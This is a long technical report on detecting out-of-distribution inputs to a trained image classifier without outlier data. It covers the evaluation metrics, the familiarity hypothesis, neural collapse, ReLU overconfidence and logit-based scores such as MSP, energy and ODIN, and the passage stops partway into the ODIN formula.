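# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a fixed classifier and no auxiliary outlier data

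## The task and its terms

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. It arises mainly with classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Developers usually train classifiers as if every later input will come from the same distribution as the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey of the field by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), calls this the closed-world assumption. It soon fails in use, as in the survey's example of a food classifier that receives a selfie.

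A classifier with three classes, cat, dog and horse, will assign one of them even to a photograph of a truck, because its last step is to pick the largest of three numbers. Photographs of cats, dogs and horses like those in the training set are in-distribution (ID) data, and the truck is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. A detector should flag the truck before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

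Researchers have studied the problem mostly on image classifiers, and there is less evidence for text, speech and other data. The same definitions apply to all of them.

### From a picture to a score

Most of the network's layers turn the pixels of the truck into features, the activations of the layer just before the last one. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, these are 2,048 numbers. The last linear layer, the head, turns the features into logits, one raw value per class. For class k it multiplies each feature by a weight belonging to that class and adds up the results:

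z_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of features, w_k the list of weights for class k, and b_k a constant. Suppose the truck produces logits of 2.0 for horse, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for cat. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The result is 0.66 for horse, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for cat. The three probabilities must add up to 1, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

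The 66% is weak evidence that the picture shows a horse. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential in the softmax, which grows so fast that a small lead among the logits becomes a large lead among the probabilities.

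Detection therefore needs a score S(x), a number computed for each input x from the logits, the features or some other part of the network, and oriented so that higher means more likely ID. The detector compares this score with a chosen threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, it accepts the input and keeps the classifier's answer; otherwise, it flags the input as OOD. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) uses this convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind a standard benchmark, uses the opposite one and flags inputs with high scores, so anyone copying a formula from one paper into another has to check the direction first.

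A detector that only reads the network's values doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't affect the classifier's in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is its accuracy on held-out inputs from the classes it was trained on.

### Measuring a detector

Two measures dominate the literature. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 9, 8 and 6, and two OOD inputs score 7 and 3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible ID-OOD pairs, all except 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often report AUROC as a percentage.

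AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the digit classifier can help detect noise even though it gives noise a top probability of 91%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel ranked inputs by top probability, digits and noise separated with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually received higher probabilities than noise did.

The second measure, FPR95, uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID at that threshold, so lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three ID inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold must drop to 6. The detector then accepts the OOD input with score 7 and rejects the one with score 3, so FPR95 is 50%.

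FPR95 also has a second definition. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, catching both OOD inputs means flagging every input with a score of 7 or lower, including the ID input with score 6, which gives an FPR95 of 33%. AUROC is 0.83 under either convention, because swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score cancel out. FPR95 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention. Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are in practice, which Krumpl and colleagues treat as unknown.

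### New classes and changed conditions

An input can differ from the training data in more than one way. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) gives the example of a vision system in a self-driving car that has learned to recognize cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to a class the system wasn't trained on. A car at night is a covariate shift because the class is familiar but the conditions have changed. The paper also gives a formula in which a semantic shift leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, which doesn't fit the bicycle example well, since pictures of bicycles are new inputs as well as a new class. Yang and colleagues' version, in which a change in the classes also changes the inputs, seems to be a better description.

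Most detection research is about detecting new classes, and this report uses OOD in that sense unless stated otherwise. Zhang and colleagues build this meaning into their formal definition, which uses distributions over pairs of an input and its label. Roughly, a second distribution is OOD if some region contains nearly all of its probability and almost none of the ID distribution's. For example, a picture of a car with the label "car" doesn't belong in a collection of labelled animals, whatever the picture looks like, but a detector receives only the picture.

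The argument for leaving changed conditions out is that a good classifier should handle them. A blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, and a system that rejects it withholds an answer it could have given. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions for medical images and privacy-sensitive settings, where the operator may want predictions only for inputs that closely match the training data, in which case a change of scanner is a good reason to refuse. They suggest a broader definition that covers both situations, under which detection should catch inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize".

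In practice, detectors do not separate the two shifts well. Zhang and colleagues took classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added corrupted, restyled and resampled pictures of the same classes to the ID test data. The AUROC of most detectors on the harder OOD sets dropped by more than ten points. For the simplest score, the largest softmax probability, it fell from 76% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, and it is one for a detector meant to find new classes. But the classifier labelled only 54% of the enlarged ID set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary test set, so some of the ID pictures flagged as OOD would have been ones it misclassified.

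### Near and far OOD

Inputs from new classes are called near OOD if they closely resemble the training classes and far OOD if they barely resemble them. For the three-animal classifier, a donkey would be near OOD and a page of printed digits far OOD. One of the ID sets Zhang and colleagues use is CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. For this set, they use pictures of other objects as near OOD data, and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far OOD data.

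This division by content breaks down for ImageNet-1K, whose thousand classes are so varied that almost anything resembles one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. The best detector that worked on an already trained ResNet-50 reached an AUROC of 78% on the near group and 96% on the far group. Part of that gap comes from grouping the sets by difficulty. When the groups are based on content, near OOD data is not always harder to detect. On CIFAR-100, using the largest softmax probability gave an AUROC of 80% on near OOD data and 78% on far.

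Krumpl and colleagues add two groups. "Extreme" OOD inputs look nothing like photographs, such as handwritten digits shown to an ImageNet classifier. "Synthetic" inputs are artificial images used to test for specific weaknesses, such as a response to sensor failure. For text, a comparable near case is an unfamiliar topic from a familiar source. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, and the AUROC for detecting posts on the other five was 75%.

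### What "fixed" and "without outliers" permit

Papers use "fixed classifier" and "no auxiliary outlier data" loosely, so one comparison can include results obtained under different rules. It helps to distinguish four settings.

| Setting | The model | OOD examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictly fixed | Weights frozen | None |
| Adjusted on ID data | Weights, or a mask over them, change | None |
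| Tuned with OOD validation data | Weights usually frozen | Used to choose the detector's settings |
| Trained with auxiliary outliers | Weights change | Used in training |

In the strict setting, the classifier's weights stay fixed and the only data are in-distribution. Detection here is purely post-hoc, meaning that the detector is added after training to a classifier that wasn't trained for detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (Gupta, Balia and colleagues, 2025) divides post-hoc methods by the data they need. Inference-time methods use the network's values for the current input. Calibration-time methods first pass training data through the trained network and store statistics, such as the average features of each class, to compare with new inputs. Someone who has downloaded a classifier without its training data is largely limited to inference-time methods.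 Neither kind requires retraining, which Yang and colleagues note can be prohibitively expensive in a production system.

In a looser sense of "fixed", a method may start from the finished classifier and adjust it on ID data. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this in two ways. One version continues to train the weights, at some risk to ID accuracy. The other learns a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the weights and can switch some of them off. The masked network supplies the score, and the original weights remain available for classification. Neither version uses OOD examples at any stage, so the method is fully outlier-free, but the network used for detection is no longer the one the developer delivered.

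It is harder to say whether OOD validation data count as auxiliary outlier data. Many detectors have a setting to choose, such as the level at which to clip large activations or the number of stored training examples to compare with. Researchers commonly choose it by trying several values on a small set of OOD examples. Because these examples aren't used to train the weights, papers often still describe the method as free of outliers. For instance, Krumpl and colleagues call all 21 of their detectors "sample-free" and rule out OOD samples during calibration, yet they tune the detectors' settings on a held-out set that contains both ID and OOD samples.

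This is still a clear advance on some earlier work, which Zhang and colleagues criticize for using the test data to choose settings. Their own benchmark keeps the validation and test classes separate, but the images often come from the same collection. For CIFAR-10, the validation set is 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, and other Tiny ImageNet images serve as near OOD test data. Someone deploying a classifier has no such sample of the inputs it will receive.

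The choice of validation set also affects the results. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several detectors on different OOD sets in turn, and FPR95 varied enough to change which detector performed best. They propose instead holding out some of the ID classes, training copies of the network without them, and tuning the detector to flag the held-out classes. The tuned detector is then applied to the original network. This method follows the strict rule on data and leaves the delivered weights unchanged, but it requires many extra training runs, 50 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A benchmark figure that depends on OOD validation data is best read as what a detector can do with that extra information.

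Auxiliary outliers go further than a hint. They are extra data from outside the training distribution that developers use to train or fine-tune the model for detection. Hendrycks and colleagues named the approach Outlier Exposure. They fine-tuned a classifier f to minimize a sum of two terms:

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_out[H(U; f(x′))]

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the correct class y receives a high probability. The second term averages H over the outliers x′, where H is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the classifier's probabilities. H is smallest when all classes receive the same probability. For the three-animal classifier, the target on a picture of a truck would be one third each for cat, dog and horse. Here λ is the weight on the second term and is unrelated to the detection threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues set this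 weight to 0.5 for images.

For the CIFAR classifiers, the training outliers used in Outlier Exposure came from a huge collection of small web images, with any that also appear in CIFAR removed. The test outliers came from other datasets. This separation is essential. Zhang and colleagues report that the training and test outliers in the first version of their benchmark shared classes, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Done properly, Outlier Exposure often improves detection considerably, but it requires suitable outliers and permission to retrain. Other methods change the original training without using outliers, so they can't be applied to a classifier that is already trained.

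This leaves a person with only a trained network and its training data. It is not obvious that these are enough to detect OOD inputs. The network was trained only to tell cats, dogs and horses apart, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that nothing in such training requires a classifier to learn what separates its classes from everything else. Yet the measured AUROCs are often far above one half. Why can such a classifier detect OOD inputs at all? And if the finished network already has this ability, why do developers usually leave it unused and let the truck be classified as a horse?

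## Why unfamiliar inputs produce different outputs

The three-animal classifier was never trained on trucks, so any difference between its outputs for a truck and a horse must come from how training changed its response to animals. Training changes that response by adjusting the features and the head to reduce the loss.

### How training strengthens familiar features

For a training picture of class y, the ordinary classification loss is −log p_y, the cross-entropy. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower this loss. Calculus gives the direction in which the features h would have to move to lower it fastest:

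w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k

For a horse picture, this direction points towards the head's weights for horse and away from the average of all the classes' weights, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. The earlier layers change so that h moves roughly in this direction. At the same time, the head's horse weights move towards h, and its cat and dog weights move away from h. After many steps, the features of horse pictures point in nearly the same direction as the horse weights.

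Training also makes the features larger. Leaving out the constants b_k, each logit equals

z_k = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

where ‖h‖ is the length of the feature vector, also called its norm, and θ_k is the angle between the features and the weights for class k. Doubling the length of h doubles every logit. Suppose a horse picture has logits of 2.0 for horse, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for cat, which gives a loss of 0.42. Doubling them raises the probability of horse from 66% to 86% and cuts the loss to 0.15. The loss approaches zero only as the gaps between logits grow without limit, so longer features keep lowering it even after the classifier labels every training picture correctly. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites this pressure to explain why unseen images tend to have shorter feature vectors.

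Training shapes a network's features for the classes it includes, but not for a new class such as trucks. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, describe a deep network as a filter that training tunes to let through whatever distinguishes its classes. A unit in a convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, gives its largest output when a patch of the input matches the pattern of the unit's weights. A picture from a new class contains fewer of the patterns that matter for the trained classes, so the network's last features tend to be weaker. The patterns it does contain rarely occur in the combinations found in training, so the features point in a direction that fits no class well. In ResNet-18 image networks, Pearce and colleagues found that both the length of the features and their highest cosine similarity with any class's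 weights tended to be lower for OOD inputs.

Weaker features are enough to lower the softmax probability. In the example above, halving the length of the features lowers the probability of horse from 86% back to 66%, the same as the truck's in the first section. An unusual direction lowers the probability less reliably, because a lower cosine can leave the top probability unchanged or even raise it if the head's weights are badly arranged. Pearce and colleagues proved that a lower cosine reduces the top probability when the class weights are equally long and evenly spread, and they found roughly this arrangement in trained networks.

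The logits show the same pattern. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared ID and OOD inputs in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and in two versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. ID inputs had a higher largest logit, and OOD inputs had higher logits for the classes the model did not predict.

### The familiarity hypothesis

If this account is right, a detector that flags the truck is responding mostly to the missing legs and fur, rather than to the wheels. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed more generally that detectors based on a classifier's logits succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and that they detect little or nothing of the novelty itself. They had in mind a detector that uses the largest logit as its score.

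In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, pictures from those six classes activated more features than pictures from the other four. On average, about ten features had a value above 1 for the known classes, compared with about six for the others. The known classes had more active features at every threshold except the very lowest.

A count like this doesn't show whether the missing features describe the object or its background. To find out, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including birds, boats and trains, from a dataset that marks which pixels belong to each object. They then blurred the object in each test picture and left the rest unchanged. A feature counted as evidence of the object's presence if its value dropped, and of its absence if its value rose. Each feature could also have a positive or negative weight for that class in the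 head, which gives four types of feature.

If the hypothesis is right, a picture of a new class should have a low largest logit mainly because "presence" features with positive weights are inactive. In the picture with the lowest largest logit, these features accounted for a drop of 6.2 compared with a typical picture of the predicted class. "Absence" features with negative weights accounted for 1.1, and the other two types together for less than 0.2. Across all 857 pictures of new classes, the positively weighted presence features explained nearly all of the variation in the largest logit.

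The same measurements show why the detector, which was weak on this data overall (AUROC 0.67), misses some inputs. In the new-class pictures with the highest scores, the presence features contributed more to the logit than they did in an average picture of the known class. These pictures contained the familiar patterns, so the score could not separate them from pictures of the known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier tends to mistake a new class for a similar known one with high confidence. A donkey shown to the three-animal classifier, for example, is likely to activate most of the features for horse.

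Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. One was that the largest logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, which measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. The logit uses only features that matter for a class, while the distance gives weight to all of them. On the CIFAR-10 split, the AUROC was 0.88 for the logit and 0.60 for the Mahalanobis score, and the logit also did better on the four other tests. However, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis score often treats features with a small norm as ID, and that rescaling all features to the same length improves it strongly. The comparison is therefore weaker support than it looks, because the score's poor result comes partly from a fault that is easy to repair, although that fault does arise because OOD features are short.

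Their second prediction was that hiding the known object in a picture would make the picture look new. When they blurred the known objects in the test pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. Their third prediction was that training on more classes would help, because the network would learn more specific features. They chose ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as new, and added the other 80 to the training data. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89, even though the score still used only the ten known classes' logits. This method can't improve a finished classifier, because it requires extra labelled data and a new training run, but the result suggests that a classifier already trained on many varied classes will be better at detecting new ones.

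They expected two more failures that they did not test. A picture with both a horse and a truck would activate all the horse features, so the detector would miss the truck. They suggested locating each object first and scoring it separately. An attacker could also hide a picture of a new class from the detector by making small changes that raise one logit.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

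As the features shrink, the output depends more and more on the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input is. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied where this leads. They found that outputs on increasingly unfamiliar inputs often drift towards what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction with the lowest average loss on the training data if the model has to ignore its input:

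f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

Here L is the loss and y_1 to y_N are the training labels. With cross-entropy, f* corresponds to the share of each class in the training data. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of cats, dogs and horses, each share is one third.

Kang and colleagues trained models on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data, such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by different customers. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. An average output of 0.5 meant that this model couldn't separate the two sets, and 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. They then measured how far the original model's predictions were from the constant solution. This distance shrank as unfamiliarity grew, with three losses and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

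These tests used covariate shifts, in which the correct answer is still one of the trained classes, so they are only indirect evidence about new classes. For the one text dataset, the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident about their mistakes, so this selection probably exaggerates the drift for text.

Kang and colleagues offer a two-part explanation and measured each part. First, the signal passing through the weights in the later layers of their networks became weaker as they rotated digits or added noise to photographs. This seems to happen because training concentrates each layer's weights on a small number of directions. Unfamiliar inputs had a larger share of their activity outside those directions, where the next layer's weights barely respond, and the loss of signal built up from layer to layer. Second, when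 the researchers removed the signal entirely by setting an intermediate layer's input to zero, the remaining biases produced an output close to the constant solution.

Kang and colleagues also trained models that predict an average and a spread. The predicted spread increased as inputs became less familiar, as expected if outputs move towards the constant solution. If unfamiliar inputs simply made every output smaller, which would be a simpler explanation, the spread would have decreased. A classifier's outputs would look much the same in either case.

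They support the mechanism with a theorem about a simplified kind of network, without biases and with inputs of norm at most 1. In a sufficiently deep and wide network of this kind, training leaves each layer with nearly a single direction that carries a strong signal. An input whose activations miss this direction at any layer produces a small final output. The theorem doesn't prove that OOD inputs will miss it, but the measurements support that hypothesis.

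Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. The first involved digits altered with a standard adversarial attack, which changes pixels in the direction that most increases the loss. The altered digits were easy to tell apart from the training data, yet they produced larger activations than normal digits and predictions further from the constant solution. The second involved a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph. Blurring the faces moved its predictions towards the constant solution, but speckled noise moved them away and raised the estimated age. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Both exceptions fit the familiarity hypothesis, because an input with no meaningful resemblance to the training data can still activate a learned feature strongly.

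The drift also partly explains why an ordinary classifier makes no use of the signal. With outputs near one third each, the three-animal classifier still picks whichever class is slightly ahead, unless someone adds a rule that acts on the change in probabilities. In a test where abstaining was the sensible choice on unfamiliar inputs, Kang and colleagues found that standard classifiers never abstained.

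### Neural collapse and the space it leaves

The shape of the ID features themselves gives another view of the signal. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed the features of image classifiers long after they had learned to label almost every training picture correctly. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, 480 models in all, and found a pattern they named neural collapse. It has four properties, which the networks approach as training continues:

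1. Variability collapse (NC1): the features of all training examples in a class gather at one point, the class mean.
2. Even spacing (NC2): measured from the average of all classes, the class means become equally long and the angle between every two of them becomes the same. With C classes, the cosine of that angle approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest equal spacing possible. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.
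3. Self-duality (NC3): the head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. Nearest class center (NC4): the classifier in effect picks the class whose mean is closest to the input's features.

With two classes, the cosine between the class means is −1, so they lie on opposite sides of the center. With three it is −1/2, which spaces them 120 degrees apart. With a thousand classes, any two means are almost at right angles. Collapse continues the clustering that cross-entropy training starts, because tight, distant and evenly spread clusters have a lower loss than loose ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, under mild conditions, the collapsed arrangement has the lowest cross-entropy loss a network can reach.

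Suppose a classifier has two features and two classes, cat and dog. Every cat has features (3, 0), every dog has features (−3, 0), and the head's weights are (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 0) for dog. The cat logit is then the first feature, the dog logit is its negative, and the second feature affects neither logit.

| Input | Features | Logits for cat and dog | Probability of cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
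| A cat | (3, 0) | 3, −3 | 0.998 |
| OOD input A | (0, 2) | 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| OOD input B | (1, 2) | 1, −1 | 0.88 |
| OOD input C | (3, 4) | 3, −3 | 0.998 |

ID features occupy only two points in the plane. Inputs A and B fall elsewhere, and each has a maximum logit below that of any cat or dog, so a simple threshold on the maximum logit detects them. Input C is also far from both points, but its logits are identical to a cat's, so only a score that uses the features themselves, such as one based on neural collapse, could detect it. Neither kind of score would detect an OOD input with features at exactly (3, 0).

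Real networks have far more room for features outside the span of the class means. In a ResNet-50, the means of ten fully collapsed classes span only nine of the 2,048 feature dimensions. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) trained two networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the average feature vector of OOD pictures became nearly perpendicular to every class mean as training went on, like input A in the sketch. However, the individual feature vectors may not be perpendicular to the class means. If half of the OOD inputs had features at (3, 2) and half at (−3, 2), their average would be (0, 2), which is perpendicular to both class means, but each input would have the logits of a cat or a dog.

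In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) subtracted the training average from each input's features, then measured the cosine between the result and the weights of the predicted class. On average, the cosine was higher for CIFAR-10 test pictures than for pictures of house numbers. The difference was already useful for detection after 50 passes through the training data, well before full collapse. They also argue that the even spacing of the classes requires long feature vectors, which would explain why OOD features tend to lie closer to the origin.

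Complete collapse is an idealization that describes the training examples. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the features of test pictures did not collapse in the same way. The features of new cat pictures spread out around the cat point, and the wider they spread, the less of the surrounding space a detector can treat as OOD without rejecting cats.

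Researchers disagree about whether tighter collapse improves detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found that it did, but that it worsened performance on data from new distributions. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) added a loss term that pulls each class's features together and found that it harmed detection. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse makes networks insensitive to simple geometric structures. Researchers also disagree about earlier evidence. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues as showing that collapsed models detect OOD inputs better, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same work as showing that collapse does harm. The sketch is compatible with either outcome. Tighter clusters leave more free space, but a network that maps every horse to one point may map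 donkeys there too. This is one reason longer training doesn't have a simple effect on detection.

### Confidence far from the data

In the sketch, an OOD input at (6, 0) would have logits of 6 and −6, and the classifier would be more confident about it than about any real cat. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such inputs exist for almost every ReLU network. This very common type of network is built from linear layers and the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

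Such a network is linear in pieces. As long as the same units stay positive and the same units stay at zero, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, with one linear formula in each. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The path αx is a straight line away from the origin. It can cross only a finite number of boundaries, so from some point on it stays in the same region for good. There the logit for class k is

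f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are that region's weights and constant. The gap between two classes' logits now grows in proportion to α, unless v_k · x happens to be the same for both. If the leading class gains only 0.1 on its rival for each unit of α, its lead is 10 by the time α has grown by 100. With two classes, a lead of 10 is a probability of 99.995%. The probability of the leading class approaches 1 as α grows. The theorem needs only the condition that no two classes have identical weights v_k within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak, and it then holds for almost every starting input x.

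So no score based only on softmax confidence can catch all such inputs, and dividing the logits by a constant first only makes the problem appear at a larger α. Using the largest logit as the score fails in the same way wherever that logit grows with α. The problem comes from the type of network. Hein and colleagues also analyzed radial basis function networks, whose units respond to the distance from stored points and have outputs near zero far from them. Far from the training data, these networks give all classes nearly equal probability. Replacing ReLU with a smoother function doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Its error grew without limit in both directions, even though a single GELU unit levels off at zero on one side.

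The theorem seems to contradict the drift towards a constant, but the two results concern different ways of moving away from the data. Hein and colleagues keep the direction of the input and increase its size. Kang and colleagues mostly change the content of the input and keep its size within normal limits. In a ReLU network without biases, like the one in Kang and colleagues' theorem, multiplying the input by α simply multiplies every output by α:

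f(αx) = α f(x)

An unfamiliar input of normal size can have small logits because it matches few learned patterns. If that input is made a hundred times larger, its logits also become a hundred times larger, and the same classifier becomes confident.

The first situation is the usual one for photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to such inputs, and Pearce and colleagues point out that checking whether an input stays within the range is trivial. Earlier evidence for the drift, from *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* by Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), also depends on inputs being of limited size. Under that condition, they found that the features of OOD inputs concentrate around one point. The theorem describes a real risk for data that may have no natural limit, such as sensor readings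 or financial figures. Checking the range of the inputs before running the classifier would remove the most extreme cases.

Such a check does little for photographs, where the problem is usually different. Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence fails on standard image tests less because of extreme extrapolation than because the network gives OOD images features that overlap with those of its own classes.

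### A by-product without a guarantee

A change to a network can affect how well it detects OOD inputs while hardly affecting how well it classifies. Pearce and colleagues deliberately made such a change in small networks trained to recognize three handwritten digits. In some of them, they fixed the head's weights in an uneven arrangement before training, and the rest of the network adapted. Every version reached a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but only the networks with evenly spread or freely trained weights reached a high AUROC when the researchers used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs.

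Ordinary training happens to produce the favorable arrangement, so detection can work with a classifier that wasn't trained for it. But it only works on inputs that lack the features of the known classes, and the training data cannot show whether future inputs will lack them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better than random detection without some assumption about which OOD inputs matter. The scores in the next sections rely on the assumption that new things will look less like cats, dogs and horses than real ones do.

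## Scoring an input from the logits

The largest logit tends to be higher for ID inputs than for OOD inputs, and the gap between it and the other logits tends to be wider. The scores in this section use one or both of these differences. They are all computed at inference time and need no training data.

### What softmax leaves out

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

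S_MSP(x) = max_k p_k

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) works as a score because an input that fits no class well usually gets a lower top probability. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, MSP reached an AUROC of 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown pictures of scenes, and also for a film-review classifier given product reviews. It reached only 61% for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and given blog text, which is much closer to its training data.

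One weakness follows from the formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by the largest exponential gives

max_k p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(z_j − z_max)

so MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Take one input with logits (9, 2, 1) and another with (5, −2, −3). In both cases the largest logit leads the others by 7 and 8, and MSP is 0.999. Softmax discards the drop of 4 in every logit, which may be the very thing that marks the second input as unfamiliar. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a real case from a WideResNet, an image network, trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 picture had an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, although the logits of the CIFAR-10 picture were clearly larger.

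MSP has a different problem when a classifier has many similar classes: it can be low for an in-distribution input just because the exact label is uncertain. Suppose a classifier has separate classes for horses and ponies, and a picture of a pony produces logits of 9 for horse, 9 for pony and 0 for cat. The two similar classes split the probability, so the MSP is only 0.5. An OOD input with logits (3, 0, 0) has an MSP of 0.91, so MSP wrongly ranks the pony as more likely to be OOD.

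### Maximum logit and energy

Using the largest logit directly avoids both problems:

S_max(x) = max_k z_k

The pony now scores 9 and the OOD input 3. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed this score for classifiers with hundreds of classes. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the score raised the AUROC from 80% to 87% on pictures of textures and from 79% to 83% on scenes. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, whose ten classes overlap little, the average AUROC rose only from 90.1% to 90.2%.

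The largest average gain in AUROC, from 76% to 86%, came from a ResNet-50 trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. Much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of 69 new kinds of scene, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 was slightly worse. The maximum logit is also a natural choice for classifiers that can give one picture several labels, because they don't use softmax.

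Energy is a closely related score that combines all the logits. Liu and colleagues define it as

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where T is a temperature, normally 1. Familiar inputs have low energy, so the score that is higher for ID inputs is the negative energy:

S_energy(x) = −E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)  for T = 1

The negative energy, −E, is the log-sum-exp of the logits. It is 9.00 for the logits (9, 2, 1), 5.00 for (5, −2, −3), and 11.19 and 7.11 for the two pictures in the WideResNet example. The minus sign in the definition of E comes from physics and causes mistakes. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula for E correctly but then states that OOD inputs usually have lower energy, when they usually have higher energy.

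Negative energy stays close to the maximum logit, exceeding it by exactly −log(max p_k). This difference is near zero for a confident prediction and is at most the logarithm of the number of classes. It has a slightly odd effect when two inputs have the same maximum logit, because the one with the less certain prediction gets the higher negative energy and is therefore scored as more in-distribution.

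Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with energy cut the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33% for the WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on textures and house numbers. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80% to 74%.

Raising the temperature made the energy score worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. As T grows, the ranking depends increasingly on the plain average of the logits, which is a poor signal. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the figures in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* imply an average logit of about 0.8 for CIFAR-10 pictures and 1.3 for house numbers, so at a very high temperature the energy score would tend to rate the house numbers as more in-distribution.

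### ODIN and the gap between logits

A high temperature does help when the score is a softmax probability. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built a detector called ODIN on this effect. It divides the logits by T before applying softmax, and it also changes the input slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_k p_k(x; T))

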